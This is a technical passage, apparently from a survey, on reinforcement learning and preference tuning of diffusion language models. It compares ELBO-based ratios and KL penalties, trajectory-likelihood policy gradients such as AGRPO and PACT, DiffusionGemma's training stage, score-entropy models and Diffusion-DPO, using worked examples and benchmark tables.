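The extra masks raised scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points. Adding masks reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't change the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood, although Lin and colleagues write that this gap becomes negligible for a well-trained model with enough samples.

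The ELBO method in the third row reached 84.8 on Countdown with only four masks, whereas the ELBO baseline in DiPOD reached 12.5, below the untuned model. Jiang and colleagues kept the training settings of diffu-GRPO for that baseline, and Lin and colleagues chose others. Using ELBOs therefore risks collapse under some settings but does not necessarily cause it.

### Ratios for tokens or for answers

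GRPO normally computes a ratio for each token. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for diffusion models by splitting the ELBO into one term per token and exponentiating each term. The terms add up to the ELBO, but each one averages a token's log-probability over many sets of visible tokens. It is not the log-probability of any choice the sampler made, so a ratio formed from two such terms has no clear meaning as an importance ratio.

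ESPO, the method in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, avoids the split by treating the whole answer as one action with one ratio. This ratio can become very large, so ESPO divides the difference in ELBOs by the number of tokens before exponentiating. If the ELBO of a 200-token answer rises by 10, the plain ratio is about 22,000 and the normalised one is 1.05. The normalised ratio fits the clipping range, but it is no longer the factor that would exactly correct for the samples coming from an older version of the model.

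### An ELBO-based KL penalty

With ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods, the program estimates the KL penalty as the average of B_θ(y) − B_ref(y) over the current model's answers. As in preference tuning, this leaves out the change in the gap, so the estimate is too low if the average gap has grown since training began and too high if it has shrunk. The difference between two lower bounds is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the divergence. If the true KL divergence is 5 and the average gap has grown by 8, the estimate is −3, even though KL divergence is never negative.

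This is a practical problem because the drift that Jiang and colleagues describe widens the gap for bad answers. If the average gap widens too, the penalty weakens as the model moves away from the reference, and a developer watching the estimate would see less movement than there was. A guaranteed range would need upper and lower bounds for both models. Its upper limit is the average of an upper bound for the trained model minus a lower bound for the reference. SPG's U can't be used as that upper bound because its missing constant is enormous. A bound like the one Ivanov and colleagues built for small blocks could work if it stayed tight enough for long answers.

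The one-pass estimate has a different limitation. In diffu-GRPO, the penalty compares the two models only on fully masked answers, so a change that affects only the predictions for partly filled answers leaves the penalty unchanged.

Noise adds another error if the program uses GRPO's estimate q − log q − 1, where q = π_ref/π_θ. Suppose again that the model has not changed and that the noise in log q has a standard deviation of 1. The estimate then averages 0.65 instead of 0, and its heavy tail makes it unstable. ESPO uses half the squared log-ratio, which is also too high, averaging 0.5 in this example, but contains no exponential.

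### When the sampler follows a different distribution

Even a perfect estimate of the random-order likelihood would leave a mismatch between training and sampling, like the one that rounding causes in autoregressive models, because the answers don't come from a random-order sampler. In SPG's experiments, the sampler filled the two positions in the current block where its proposed tokens were most probable. It drew tokens at a temperature of 0.9 during training (0.3 for Sudoku) and always took the most probable token during testing.

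*GDSD* writes the sampler's distribution as a product over denoising steps, where each step contributes the probability of choosing certain positions and the probabilities of the tokens placed there. The ELBO has no term for the sampler's choice of positions, so an importance ratio made from two ELBOs converts between two distributions, neither of which produced the answers.

Turok and colleagues' exact replay method does not help here because the order in which the sampler fills the blanks depends on random draws. The sampler draws a token for every blank and then keeps the two with the highest confidence.

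Filling positions in parallel can also make the update change the wrong predictions. Suppose the sampler fills both blanks in the city example in one step and writes "New Angeles". The answer gets a low reward, and the ELBO update lowers, among other things, the probability of "Angeles" next to a visible "New". That probability was already close to zero and did not cause the mistake. The sampler made the mistake by drawing the two tokens independently, and the model can rule it out within a single step only by always choosing the same city. Reinforcement learning with a parallel sampler may therefore reduce the variety of a model's answers even when all valid answers earn the same reward.

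The mismatch also suggests another explanation for DiPOD's gains. DiPOD's derivation assumes that the answers come from the distribution the ELBO describes, but in practice they come from the confidence-based sampler. Raising their ELBO trains the random-order model to imitate that sampler, which would bring the two distributions closer and could stabilise training even if the gap did not change. The experiments on large models do not separate the two effects.

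Some methods avoid ELBO ratios, including GDSD, which trains the denoiser's predictions directly. For SPG, at least, the mismatch did not limit the improvement to one sampler. *SPG* tested the tuned models with other block sizes, with no blocks and with random filling orders, and its method still outperformed the others on average across the four reasoning benchmarks.

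## Tuning on the probability of the whole denoising run

An ELBO averages over all the orders in which a model might have written an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself, so the training program can record the order the sampler followed. The trajectory likelihood of that run is easy to compute, so several methods tune the model on runs instead of outputs. This does not help DPO, because preference datasets contain finished answers without the runs that produced them.

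### Why the gradient is exact

Each denoising step can be treated as a decision. The sampler sees a partly filled text, chooses which positions to fill and which tokens to put there, and receives a reward only when no masks are left. With z₀ as the fully masked answer and z_t as the text after step t, a run σ of T steps has the probability

π(σ | x) = π(z₁ | x, z₀) × π(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × π(z_T | x, z_{T−1})

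The likelihood of an answer y is the sum of π(σ | x) over all runs that end in y, and all of those runs earn the same reward. The expected reward is therefore the same whether one sums over answers or over runs:

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), over answers y = Σ π(σ | x) r(x, y), over runs σ that end in some y

Using ∇π = π ∇log π again gives

∇J = average of r(x, y) × ∇log π(σ | x), over runs σ drawn from the model

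This is the gradient of the original objective, and it doesn't contain the likelihood of the answer. Raajesh and colleagues use this derivation, and so does *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026). As in an ordinary policy gradient, an advantage can replace the reward.

The same argument holds for a single answer. The gradient of log π(y | x) is the average of ∇log π(σ | x) over the runs that end in y, with each run weighted by how often it occurs. The toy text AB shows how this differs from the ELBO. Nine out of ten runs that end in AB fill the left position first. Only the remaining tenth involve predicting A beside a visible B. That prediction has probability 0.1, so its log-probability has a slope of 1/0.1 = 10. The average slope over all the runs is therefore 1, which is correct, since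 raising the 0.1 to 0.11 raises the likelihood of AB by 1%, from 0.25 to 0.2525. The ELBO weights both orders equally and gives a slope of 5.

Importance ratios behave similarly. In the earlier example, the change to the denoiser left the likelihood of AB at 0.25 but moved the left-first run from 0.45 to 0.495 and the right-first run from 0.05 to 0.005. The runs therefore have ratios of 1.1 and 0.1. When the old model produces AB, it uses the left-first run 90% of the time, so the average ratio is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the true ratio for AB. The ratio estimated from the two ELBOs is 0.33.

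### What it costs

Scoring a run takes one pass of the denoiser per step, so a 256-token answer generated two tokens at a time takes 128 passes. The log-probability of a run is a sum over steps, so the program can process the steps one by one to avoid running out of memory, but it still has to run all 128 passes.

The gradient is also noisy. If an answer fails because of one bad token at step 90, the plain formula lowers the probability of all 128 steps. Many samples would average this out, but each update uses only a few. The order adds more noise, because two runs that reach the same answer in different orders give different gradients.

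Finally, the gradient is exact only for the average reward under the sampler that produced the runs, including its temperature and its rule for choosing positions. Most of the experiments below use a random sampler for training and one that always takes the most probable token for testing, so the theory does not strictly cover their test scores. In practice the gains often carry over. Raajesh and colleagues trained LLaDA with blocks of 32 tokens and then tested it without blocks, which is much harder for this model. The tuned model scored 63.1% on GSM8K, compared with 23.9% before tuning and 58.8% for SPG.

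### A KL penalty on runs

The probability of a run equals the probability of its answer times the probability of the run given that answer. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model and the reference model, and averaging over runs from the trained model, gives

KL between runs = KL between outputs + average over answers y of KL( π(σ | x, y) ‖ π_ref(σ | x, y) )

The last term compares how the two models arrive at the same answer. It cannot be negative, so the KL between runs is always at least as large as the KL between outputs. Limiting the KL between runs therefore also limits the KL between outputs, and the program can estimate the KL between runs without bias from the runs it has already sampled. The ELBO-based penalty has neither property.

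The limit is stricter than necessary because it also penalizes harmless changes of order. In the AB example, the likelihood stays at 0.25, but the share of AB's runs that start on the left rises from 90% to 99%, which makes the last term 0.071 for this answer. The difference between the two ELBOs is −1.10, so an ELBO-based penalty would treat the same change as a move towards the reference model.

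The extra strictness need not change the best model. Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, give the solution when the penalty applies to runs:

π*(σ | x) = π_ref(σ | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Summing over the runs that end in y gives π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), the same best model as before. This model reaches each answer by the same mixture of orders as the reference model, so the last term in the KL formula is zero.

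This solution assumes that the model can represent every distribution over runs. A model with a parallel sampler cannot, because it samples the tokens filled in the same step independently, and the best distribution may require those tokens to depend on each other.

The bound must also include the probability of the chosen positions. Suppose tuning leaves every token prediction unchanged but switches the sampler from always starting on the left to always starting on the right. The probability of AB falls from 0.45 to 0.05, yet a penalty based only on the tokens stays at zero. But if a fixed rule chooses the positions, the KL between runs is infinite when the tuned model fills a position that the reference model would never have chosen at that step. A usable bound therefore needs a sampler that gives every masked position some chance of being next.

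### From images to text

The method comes from image generation, where Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). DDPO treats denoising an image as a series of decisions. Each step draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the network's prediction, so the probability density of the step has a simple formula. Kunde and colleagues note that image models are orders of magnitude smaller than language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which made it practical to use every step.

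Many newer image models use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction and the sampler follows it without adding noise. The starting noise determines every later step, so there are no step probabilities to train on. Flow-GRPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to each step and adjusts the direction to compensate, so that in theory the distribution of images at every stage stays the same. Each step then has a normal distribution, and GRPO can compute the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old models.

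For text, TraceRL applies a PPO-like objective to the tokens in the order the sampler decoded them, as *T⋆* (2026) describes. In the simplest version, every token gets the reward of the finished answer. TraceRL can also train a second network to predict the reward from partly filled texts. In that case, it averages rewards and predictions within each denoising step and gives all its tokens the same advantage. *dVLA-RL* (2026) uses the probability of whole runs, including the choice of positions, for robot policies that output actions as discrete tokens.

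Amortized group relative policy optimization (AGRPO), from *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (Zhan, 2025), reduces the computation by training on a random sample of the denoising steps. For example, picking 16 of 128 steps at random, adding up their contributions and multiplying by 8 gives a noisier but unbiased estimate of the sum over all 128.

AGRPO's reported results on Countdown vary widely. An early version of the paper reported 40.0%, and the current version reports 79.7%, while Singh and Belilovsky obtained 42.2% with the released code. On GSM8K, they got 85.1%.

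### Deciding which steps deserve credit

Kunde and colleagues replace the single reward for the whole run with a separate advantage for each step:

∇J = sum over steps t of the average of [r(x, y) − V(z_{t−1})] × ∇log π(z_t | x, z_{t−1})

V(z) is the average reward the model gets by continuing from the partly filled text z. If a half-finished Sudoku leads to a correct solution 95% of the time, the next step gets an advantage of 0.05 when the run succeeds and −0.95 when it fails. Like any baseline, V leaves the average gradient unchanged because it does not depend on the outcome of the step.

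Computing V properly would require many continuations from every partial text. Kunde and colleagues use an estimate that takes much less computation. The denoiser already predicts a token for every blank at each step, so they fill all the blanks with the top predictions and use the reward of the result. This estimate is poor early in a run. A poor estimate doesn't reduce the noise in the gradient, but the average gradient stays correct with any estimate that depends only on the text before the step.

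With answers of 256 tokens, adding the stepwise advantages to the method raised LLaDA's score from 81.6% to 85.2% on Countdown, from 93.6% to 94.3% on Sudoku, and from 37.8% to 40.4% on MATH500, but lowered it from 86.0% to 84.6% on GSM8K. Kunde and colleagues suggest that a half-finished puzzle is a good guide to the final result, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem may depend on steps the model has not yet written.

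Their method also trains on only a few steps per run, choosing those where the denoiser's predictions have the highest entropy, meaning the model is least certain. They prove that the error from skipping the other steps is at most proportional to the total entropy of the skipped steps. Unlike AGRPO's random choice, this selection biases the gradient. But in their comparison the model learned faster with it than with random selection, so some bias may be worth accepting to reduce noise.

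They also tested how many steps per run to train on, with a fixed budget of 384 GPU-hours. Four steps allowed about 4,400 updates and gave 83.4% on GSM8K. Eight steps allowed 3,600 updates and gave 86.0%, while sixteen allowed 2,400 and gave 83.4%.

Singh and Belilovsky's method, PACT, assigns credit by comparing each step with the reference model. Let h(z) be the average of exp(r/β) when the reference model completes the partial text z. The best model for the reward and the KL penalty then satisfies

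π*(z_t | x, z_{t−1}) / π_ref(z_t | x, z_{t−1}) = h(z_t) / h(z_{t−1})

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. If a step raises the reference model's chance of success from 20% to 60%, h rises from 2.28 to 4.83, so the best model takes that step 2.12 times as often as the reference model. A step that doesn't change the chance of success has the same probability under both models.

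PACT trains a small network to predict log h, and trains the language model so that each step's log-ratio matches the change in that prediction. It needs no importance ratios, and on GSM8K it reached AGRPO's best score with about half the compute. The practical version falls short of the theory in two ways. The small network learns mainly to predict the average of r/β, which is lower than the ideal log h when the result is uncertain, and the loss leaves out the choice of positions.

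The number of steps scored per run hardly affected PACT. Its GSM8K score was 88.4% with 8 steps, 89.1% with 16, 88.6% with 32 and 89.4% with 64. Singh and Belilovsky conclude that most of the noise comes from differences between runs, so generating more runs helps more than scoring more steps of each.

### Mask-aware policy gradients

Many of these methods compute the probability of the tokens but treat the chosen positions as given. With a fixed rule, such as filling the most confident position first, a tiny change in the network usually doesn't change which position is chosen. The gradient then contains no information about the order of filling, although a larger update can abruptly change that order.

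Raajesh and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a random one. If sᵢ is the model's confidence at position i, the sampler picks that position with probability

p(i) = exp(sᵢ/κ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/κ), summed over all masked positions j

To fill several positions in one step, it repeats the draw without the positions already chosen. The temperature κ controls the randomness, and as κ approaches zero the sampler goes back to always picking the most confident position. The log-probability of a run now has two parts:

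log π(σ | x) = sum over steps of [ log p(chosen positions) + log p(tokens placed there) ]

The policy gradient multiplies the gradient of both parts by the advantage. The position part needs no extra passes because the confidences come from the same predictions as the tokens.

A small counterexample shows why the position part matters. A model writes two letters, each a or b, and earns a reward of 1 if the first letter is a. Suppose it writes a in the first position with probability 0.8 if it fills that position first, but only 0.4 if the second position is already filled. Starting with the first position is better, but the model's top prediction for the second position has probability 0.9, so with κ = 0.1 the sampler starts with the second position 73% of the time, and the expected reward is 0.51.

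If the model gave each option for the second letter a probability of 0.5, the sampler would start on the right only 5% of the time and the expected reward would rise to 0.78. The full gradient finds this improvement. A gradient that considers only the tokens can't, because the second letter doesn't affect the reward and so the token gradient for that prediction is zero on average. As a side effect, training can make the model's prediction for a letter less confident purely to change the order in which the letters are filled in.

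The following scores are for LLaDA 8B Instruct with 512-token answers. The two versions trained on denoising runs differ only in the position part.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 79.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 40.4 |
| SPG | 84.5 | 41.8 | 41.1 | 50.8 |
| Runs, tokens only | 84.8 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 50.9 |
| Runs, tokens and positions | 87.1 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 53.4 |

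Adding the positions raised every score by 2.3 to 3.3 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because in a separate test with 128-token answers, the final GSM8K accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points across three random seeds. The version with tokens only did about as well as SPG, so switching from likelihood bounds to runs made little difference by itself in this experiment. However, both run-based versions used a shortcut that makes their gradients inexact.

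Singh and Belilovsky found the opposite effect in PACT. Training the choice of positions lowered its GSM8K score from 89.1% to 87.7%, or to 88.6% when a separate part of the network made the choice. These differences are not much larger than the statistical error of about one point. The results could also differ because PACT ties the order to the reference model's, while Raajesh and colleagues use no KL penalty and let the order change freely.

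For answers of 256 tokens, the published results compare as follows:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| AGRPO, as run by Singh and Belilovsky | 85.1 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 83.2 |
| Stepwise advantages | 84.6 | 40.4 | 85.2 | 94.3 |
| Mask-aware policy gradients | 85.9 | 42.2 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| PACT | 89.1 | 44.4 | 79.9 | 99.5 |

These figures come from runs with different training budgets, and the Sudoku prompts included solved examples for every method except stepwise advantages. Singh and Belilovsky also used test accuracy to choose the best of many checkpoints for both PACT and their run of AGRPO.

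### Merging steps brings bias back

Raajesh and colleagues use a shortcut called StepMerge, which comes from an earlier method, d2. It divides a run into segments and scores all the tokens in a segment as if the sampler had filled them in a single step. In their main experiments, they merged each run's 128 steps into 32 segments and scored 12 of those.

Merging steps changes the probabilities. A left-first run that writes AB has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the program merges the two steps, it scores both letters with everything masked and gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it no longer scores B with A visible. Merging a whole run into a single segment would give the same token probabilities as diffu-GRPO's one-pass estimate.

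Raajesh and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence between the exact distribution over runs and the merged one. For an answer of n tokens, it is

n × log(T/N + 1) + n × (ε_tok + ε_pos)

where N is the number of segments, and the two ε terms limit how much the log-probabilities of tokens and positions change within a segment. Even if both are zero, an answer of 256 tokens with 128 steps and 32 segments gives a bound of 412 nats. The theorem thus gives no practical assurance that the merged gradient is close to the exact one.

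Experiments suggest that merging steps can noticeably lower accuracy, but that the faster training is sometimes worth the loss. In DCoLT, an earlier method that trains a separate network part to choose positions, merging raised the number of updates per hour from 48 to 280 and lowered the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 80.1%. In Raajesh and colleagues' method, finer segments did not consistently help. With 16 segments scored per run and answers of 128 tokens, dividing the run into 16, 32 or 64 segments gave GSM8K scores of 80.6%, 81.3% and 80.2%, respectively. Finer segments have less bias, but the 16 scored segments then cover less of the run.

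### How Google trained DiffusionGemma

After supervised fine-tuning, DiffusionGemma wrote good text only when it took many denoising steps. When Google limited it to 48 steps per block of 256 tokens, it often started repeating the same words. The second training stage, which the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls sampler distillation and reinforcement learning (SD·RL), was meant to improve the answers and speed up the sampler at the same time.

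In this stage, the model acts as its own teacher. It generates runs with a high limit on the number of steps, and every update uses a joint objective to raise the expected reward and train the model to reach the teacher's results in fewer steps. The report's account of this stage gives no formula for the objective and does not specify whether the reward part uses trajectory likelihoods, a lower bound or no likelihood at all, so it is unclear which of the guarantees discussed here apply.

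We could compute the probability of a run for DiffusionGemma's sampler. At each step, it keeps the tokens with the lowest entropy, up to a fixed total, and replaces the others with random tokens from the vocabulary. The kept tokens have known probabilities, and the random ones are equally likely. Since the finished model needs only about 12 steps per block, scoring every step would take far less compute than for LLaDA. However, the sampler chooses positions by a fixed rule, so an ordinary gradient would miss the effect of changes in the order of positions.

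SD·RL makes the model's predictions more certain, and the sampler stops early when their average entropy is very low and the top predictions have stopped changing. The teacher's runs therefore get shorter during training, which pushes the model towards still fewer steps. Google found it useful to keep training even after the reward had levelled off, because the model kept getting faster.

The average score on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose by 10 points. The number of tokens per pass went from 5 to nearly 20, and answers became almost half as long. The shorter answers save time but lose some of the benefit of longer reasoning. These results are for the whole stage, so the effects of the reward and the distillation cannot be separated.

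A team outside Google took a different route when it tuned the released model further. Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026), in *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, found that replaying a run in BF16 changed its log-probabilities by about 0.1, a case of training-inference mismatch. An error of that size changes an importance ratio by about 10%, so they used a plain policy gradient without ratios:

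loss = −(1/D) × Σ Aⱼ × Σ log p(yᵢ), over answers j and the supervised positions i of each answer

Here D is the total number of supervised positions. When every attempt by the model failed but a teacher model succeeded, they trained on the teacher's predictions instead. They started from a checkpoint they had already distilled from several teachers, and the training raised accuracy on tool calls from 70.2% to 88.6% but lowered accuracy on mathematics from 72.5% to 69.7%.

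To limit such side effects, Lu and colleagues tested a KL penalty that compares the model's token predictions with those of the distilled checkpoint on partly denoised texts. The penalty leaves out the choice of positions, so it does not bound the KL between outputs. They adjusted its weight at every update to keep its gradient at a tenth of the main gradient's size, and the required weight varied by a factor of 216 within a single run. A fixed weight β would have made the penalty far too weak at some updates or far too strong at others.

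## Score-based and flow-based substitutes

A score gives the slope of log p(x) but not its value. Adding up the slope along a path from x to y gives log p(y) − log p(x). To get log p(x) itself, the path has to lead to a point whose probability is already known. Diffusion models for images have such a point because they learn a separate score for every noise level, and the distribution at the highest level is a simple normal one.

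### A likelihood from a deterministic path

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, treat noising as a continuous process. In each short time dt, the image x moves by f(x, t) dt and receives random noise of strength g(t). With p_t as the distribution of images at time t, they show that a process without any randomness passes through the same distributions:

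dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ₓ log p_t(x)

This is the probability-flow equation. Solved backwards from noise, it is a sampler whose only randomness is the starting point. Solved forwards from a finished image, it finds the one starting point that leads to that image. The likelihood follows from

log p₀(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f̃(x(t), t) dt

where f̃ is the right-hand side of the probability-flow equation with the network's score filled in. The divergence ∇·f̃ measures how fast the flow spreads neighbouring points apart. Spreading lowers the density, so the integral adds back what the path lost.

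Suppose the data are single numbers with a standard normal distribution, and the noise raises their standard deviation from 1 to 10. The flow then multiplies every number by 10, so a path that starts at 1 ends at 10. The final density at 10 is 0.0242. Since the flow stretched everything tenfold, the original density at 1 is ten times that, or 0.242, which matches the standard normal density at 1.

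Each point along the path needs a pass through the network, and the passes must run one after another. *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (2023) puts the total at thousands of passes for one likelihood. The divergence is a sum of one derivative per coordinate, or 3,072 derivatives for a 32 × 32 colour photograph. Song and colleagues therefore estimate it by drawing a random vector ε and computing εᵀJε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f̃. This computation takes about as long as one ordinary pass. If J is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1s on its diagonal and 2s elsewhere, and the entries of ε are +1 or −1, the estimate is 6 or −2 with equal probability. The average of these is the true divergence, 2. The likelihood is therefore exact only in the sense that more samples and smaller steps can make the error as small as desired.

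On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the ELBO had given an existing image model 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value, depending on its training loss. The probability flow gave 3.28, where lower is better, a difference of roughly 900 nats per image. The looseness of the bound is not the only cause of this difference, because Song and colleagues added random noise to the pixel values before measuring, and the two figures describe different samplers.

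*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that one score network defines two distributions, one for the sampler that adds noise at each step and one for the probability flow. They would match if the score were perfect, but a learned score is not. In Song and colleagues' tests with one type of noise process and 1,000 steps, the probability flow scored 15.41 on FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, while a random sampler scored 4.98. Adding random correction steps lowered the probability flow's score to 3.51, but the likelihood formula no longer describes the sampler once those steps are added.

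DPO with these likelihoods would keep its guarantee only for the deterministic sampler. This is rarely practical because every training update would require solving the sampler's differential equation, which *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* describes as too computationally demanding for large models. Noise in the divergence estimate would also bias DPO's loss and any importance ratio, as noise in an ELBO estimate does.

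Text has no direct equivalent of the probability flow. *An ODE-Based Sampler for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Gourevitch, Janati and colleagues, 2026) explains that a deterministic map between finitely many states cannot split one state's probability among several. Masked diffusion starts from a single state, the fully masked text, so a deterministic sampler would produce the same text every time. The paper's sampler therefore gives every pair of position and token its own random number at the start. These numbers then change deterministically, and a token appears when its number reaches zero. The sampler produces text of about the same quality as an ordinary one with the same number of passes. But many sets of starting numbers lead to the same text, so the text's likelihood is again a sum over hidden possibilities.

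### Score entropy and ratios between texts

*Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (Lou, Meng and Ermon, 2023) trains a network to directly output the ratios p(y)/p(x) between texts that differ in one token, which are the text version of a score. For a text of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, one pass gives about 51 million ratios.

An earlier method trained such ratios with a squared error and tended to diverge. A ratio must be positive, but squared error barely distinguishes a prediction slightly above zero from one slightly below. Lou and colleagues replaced it with score entropy. For a predicted ratio s and a true ratio r, the loss is

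s − r log s + r (log r − 1)

The loss is zero when the prediction s equals r. If r is 2, the loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 4, 0.39 for 1 and 8.6 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. Because r is unknown, training instead uses p(y | x₀)/p(x | x₀), where p(y | x₀) and p(x | x₀) are the probabilities that adding noise to a known training text x₀ produces y and x. The noising procedure determines both probabilities, and their ratio averages to r over the texts x₀ that could have produced x.

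Multiplying ratios along a chain of one-token changes compares texts that differ in more places. Suppose that AA, AB, BA and BB have probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3:

| Path | First ratio | Second ratio | Product, p(BB)/p(AA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA → AB → BB | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| AA → BA → BB | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

With correct ratios, both paths give 1.5. If the network outputs 2 instead of 3 for the step from BA to BB, the second path gives 1.0. BB is then either 1.5 times as probable as AA or equally probable, depending on the path. No distribution over the four texts has these ratios, but the network's architecture doesn't prevent it from outputting them.

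DPO needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities under each model, given the same prompt, so consistent ratios would be enough to run it exactly without likelihoods. But real answers differ in too many positions for this to work, because errors in the ratios multiply. If two answers differ in 200 positions and each single-position ratio is 1% too high, the product is too high by a factor of about 7.

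The path also tends to include very unlikely texts. Changing "New York" to "Los Angeles" one token at a time produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" along the way, so the product contains one tiny ratio and one enormous one. Networks estimate such extreme ratios least accurately. *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion* (2026) shows that when the ratio between neighbouring texts has no upper limit, a model may have to estimate an arbitrarily large number from very little data, with a correspondingly large error.

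In practice, therefore, score-entropy models use a bound on the likelihood. Lou and colleagues prove that the score entropy, summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, gives an ELBO. Their small masked diffusion model reached a perplexity of at most 40.6 on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 41.6 for GPT-2. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, its upper bound was 50.9 and GPT-2's perplexity was 45.0. Because the diffusion figures are upper bounds and GPT-2's are exact, the LAMBADA result does not prove that the diffusion model is worse.

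A model trained to predict probability ratios (scores) learns no more than one trained to fill in blanks (a denoiser). *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (Casado Noguerales, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) derives exact conversions between the two and finds that networks trained either way agree after conversion. DPO with a score-entropy bound therefore guarantees only what VRPO does, that the tuned model is optimal for a reward that includes the change in the gap between the bound and the exact log-likelihood.

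### When the loss equals the log-likelihood

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Discrete Diffusion* that these losses are more than bounds, calling score entropy "an exact and theoretically grounded estimator of the log-likelihood". For masked diffusion, they prove that the ELBO formula gives the exact log-likelihood of a text under the data distribution if the masking rate reaches 1 and every prediction in the formula is correct for that distribution. In practice, developers have to use the network's predictions instead, which gives the ordinary ELBO.

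For the toy text AB, whose denoiser gives inconsistent predictions, Jeon and colleagues' estimator would converge to 0.15 instead of the true 0.25, however many masks it averaged. Casado Noguerales and colleagues state that the ELBO equals the log-likelihood for every text if the learned denoising process exactly reverses the noising process.

They also show that when that condition fails, the negative ELBO, averaged over the data, equals the entropy of the data plus a KL divergence between two distributions over complete runs. The KL term penalises a model that produces the right texts through the wrong runs.

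The condition is harder to meet in alignment than in pretraining because tuning deliberately moves the model away from the data. The network would have to become a perfect denoiser for its own new distribution, and apart from DiPOD's self-distillation, the preference losses and policy gradients in earlier sections do not train it to do that. Jeon and colleagues suggest that their identity helps explain why VRPO is stable, since exact values, unlike bounds, can be safely subtracted. That explanation holds only to the extent that the tuned denoiser meets the condition.

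The accuracy checks used artificial DNA. In one, a small model learned from a million samples of just 128 possible sequences, each eight letters long. In the other, each letter in a sequence depended on the previous four. The estimates closely matched the true likelihoods in both checks. With so much data and such simple rules, the networks were probably close to perfect, so the condition nearly held.

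One likelihood estimator for LLaDA masks m tokens of an L-token answer with probability proportional to 1/m and multiplies every sum of log-probabilities by the same number, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/L. For a 200-token answer this number is 5.9, whereas previously an estimate from a single masked token multiplied that token's log-probability by 200. On HellaSwag, with 128 masks, the change reduced the variance from 71.0 to 11.6. The evaluation on LLaDA covers only variance because the model's true likelihoods are unknown.

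Jeon and colleagues also used the same masks for two different answers, whereas VRPO shares masks between two models for the same answer. In a test on 500 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with 20 masks each, sharing cut the variance of the estimated log-ratio from 16,515 to 2,335. The standard deviation is still about 48, which makes the estimate far too noisy for an importance ratio.

### Diffusion-DPO: differences in denoising error

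Image models usually learn to predict the noise ε in a corrupted image x_t, and a lower prediction error takes the place of a higher likelihood. Let e_θ(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² be the squared error at a random noise level t, and e_ref(x) the reference model's error on the same corrupted image. For a preferred image x_w and a rejected one x_l, Diffusion-DPO minimises

−log σ( −βTω × { [e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w)] − [e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l)] } )

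T is the number of denoising steps and ω is a weight for the noise level. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this loss to adapt image generators to the safety preferences of individual users.

The derivation starts with DPO on complete denoising runs. The loss applies −log σ to a preference score averaged over the runs that could have produced the two images. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that, because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality lets the average be taken outside it, which gives a larger loss. For example, if two denoising steps give scores of 4 and −2, the loss at their average of 1 is 0.31, while the average of the two losses is 1.07. With the average outside, training can use one random step per pair instead of complete runs.

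VRPO draws extra masks to reduce this kind of excess, whereas Diffusion-DPO uses the inflated value as its objective. Diffusion-DPO therefore minimises an upper bound on its original loss. This step does not use a lower bound on the likelihood.

The remaining step is an approximation, because the runs a model would have used to make a given image are unknown. Diffusion-DPO instead adds fresh noise to the finished image. It also replaces the log-probabilities of the steps with ordinary denoising losses, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes. The resulting loss is no longer guaranteed to lie above the exact loss. A variant called D3PO takes the noisy images from the model's own runs.

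DPO's guarantee holds only approximately for Diffusion-DPO. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) finds that, with samples drawn from the reference model, Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises the KL divergence from the best model's runs to the tuned model's runs. An exact minimum would also give the right outputs, since two models with the same runs have the same outputs. Training with a finite number of pairs and an imperfect network does not reach that minimum.

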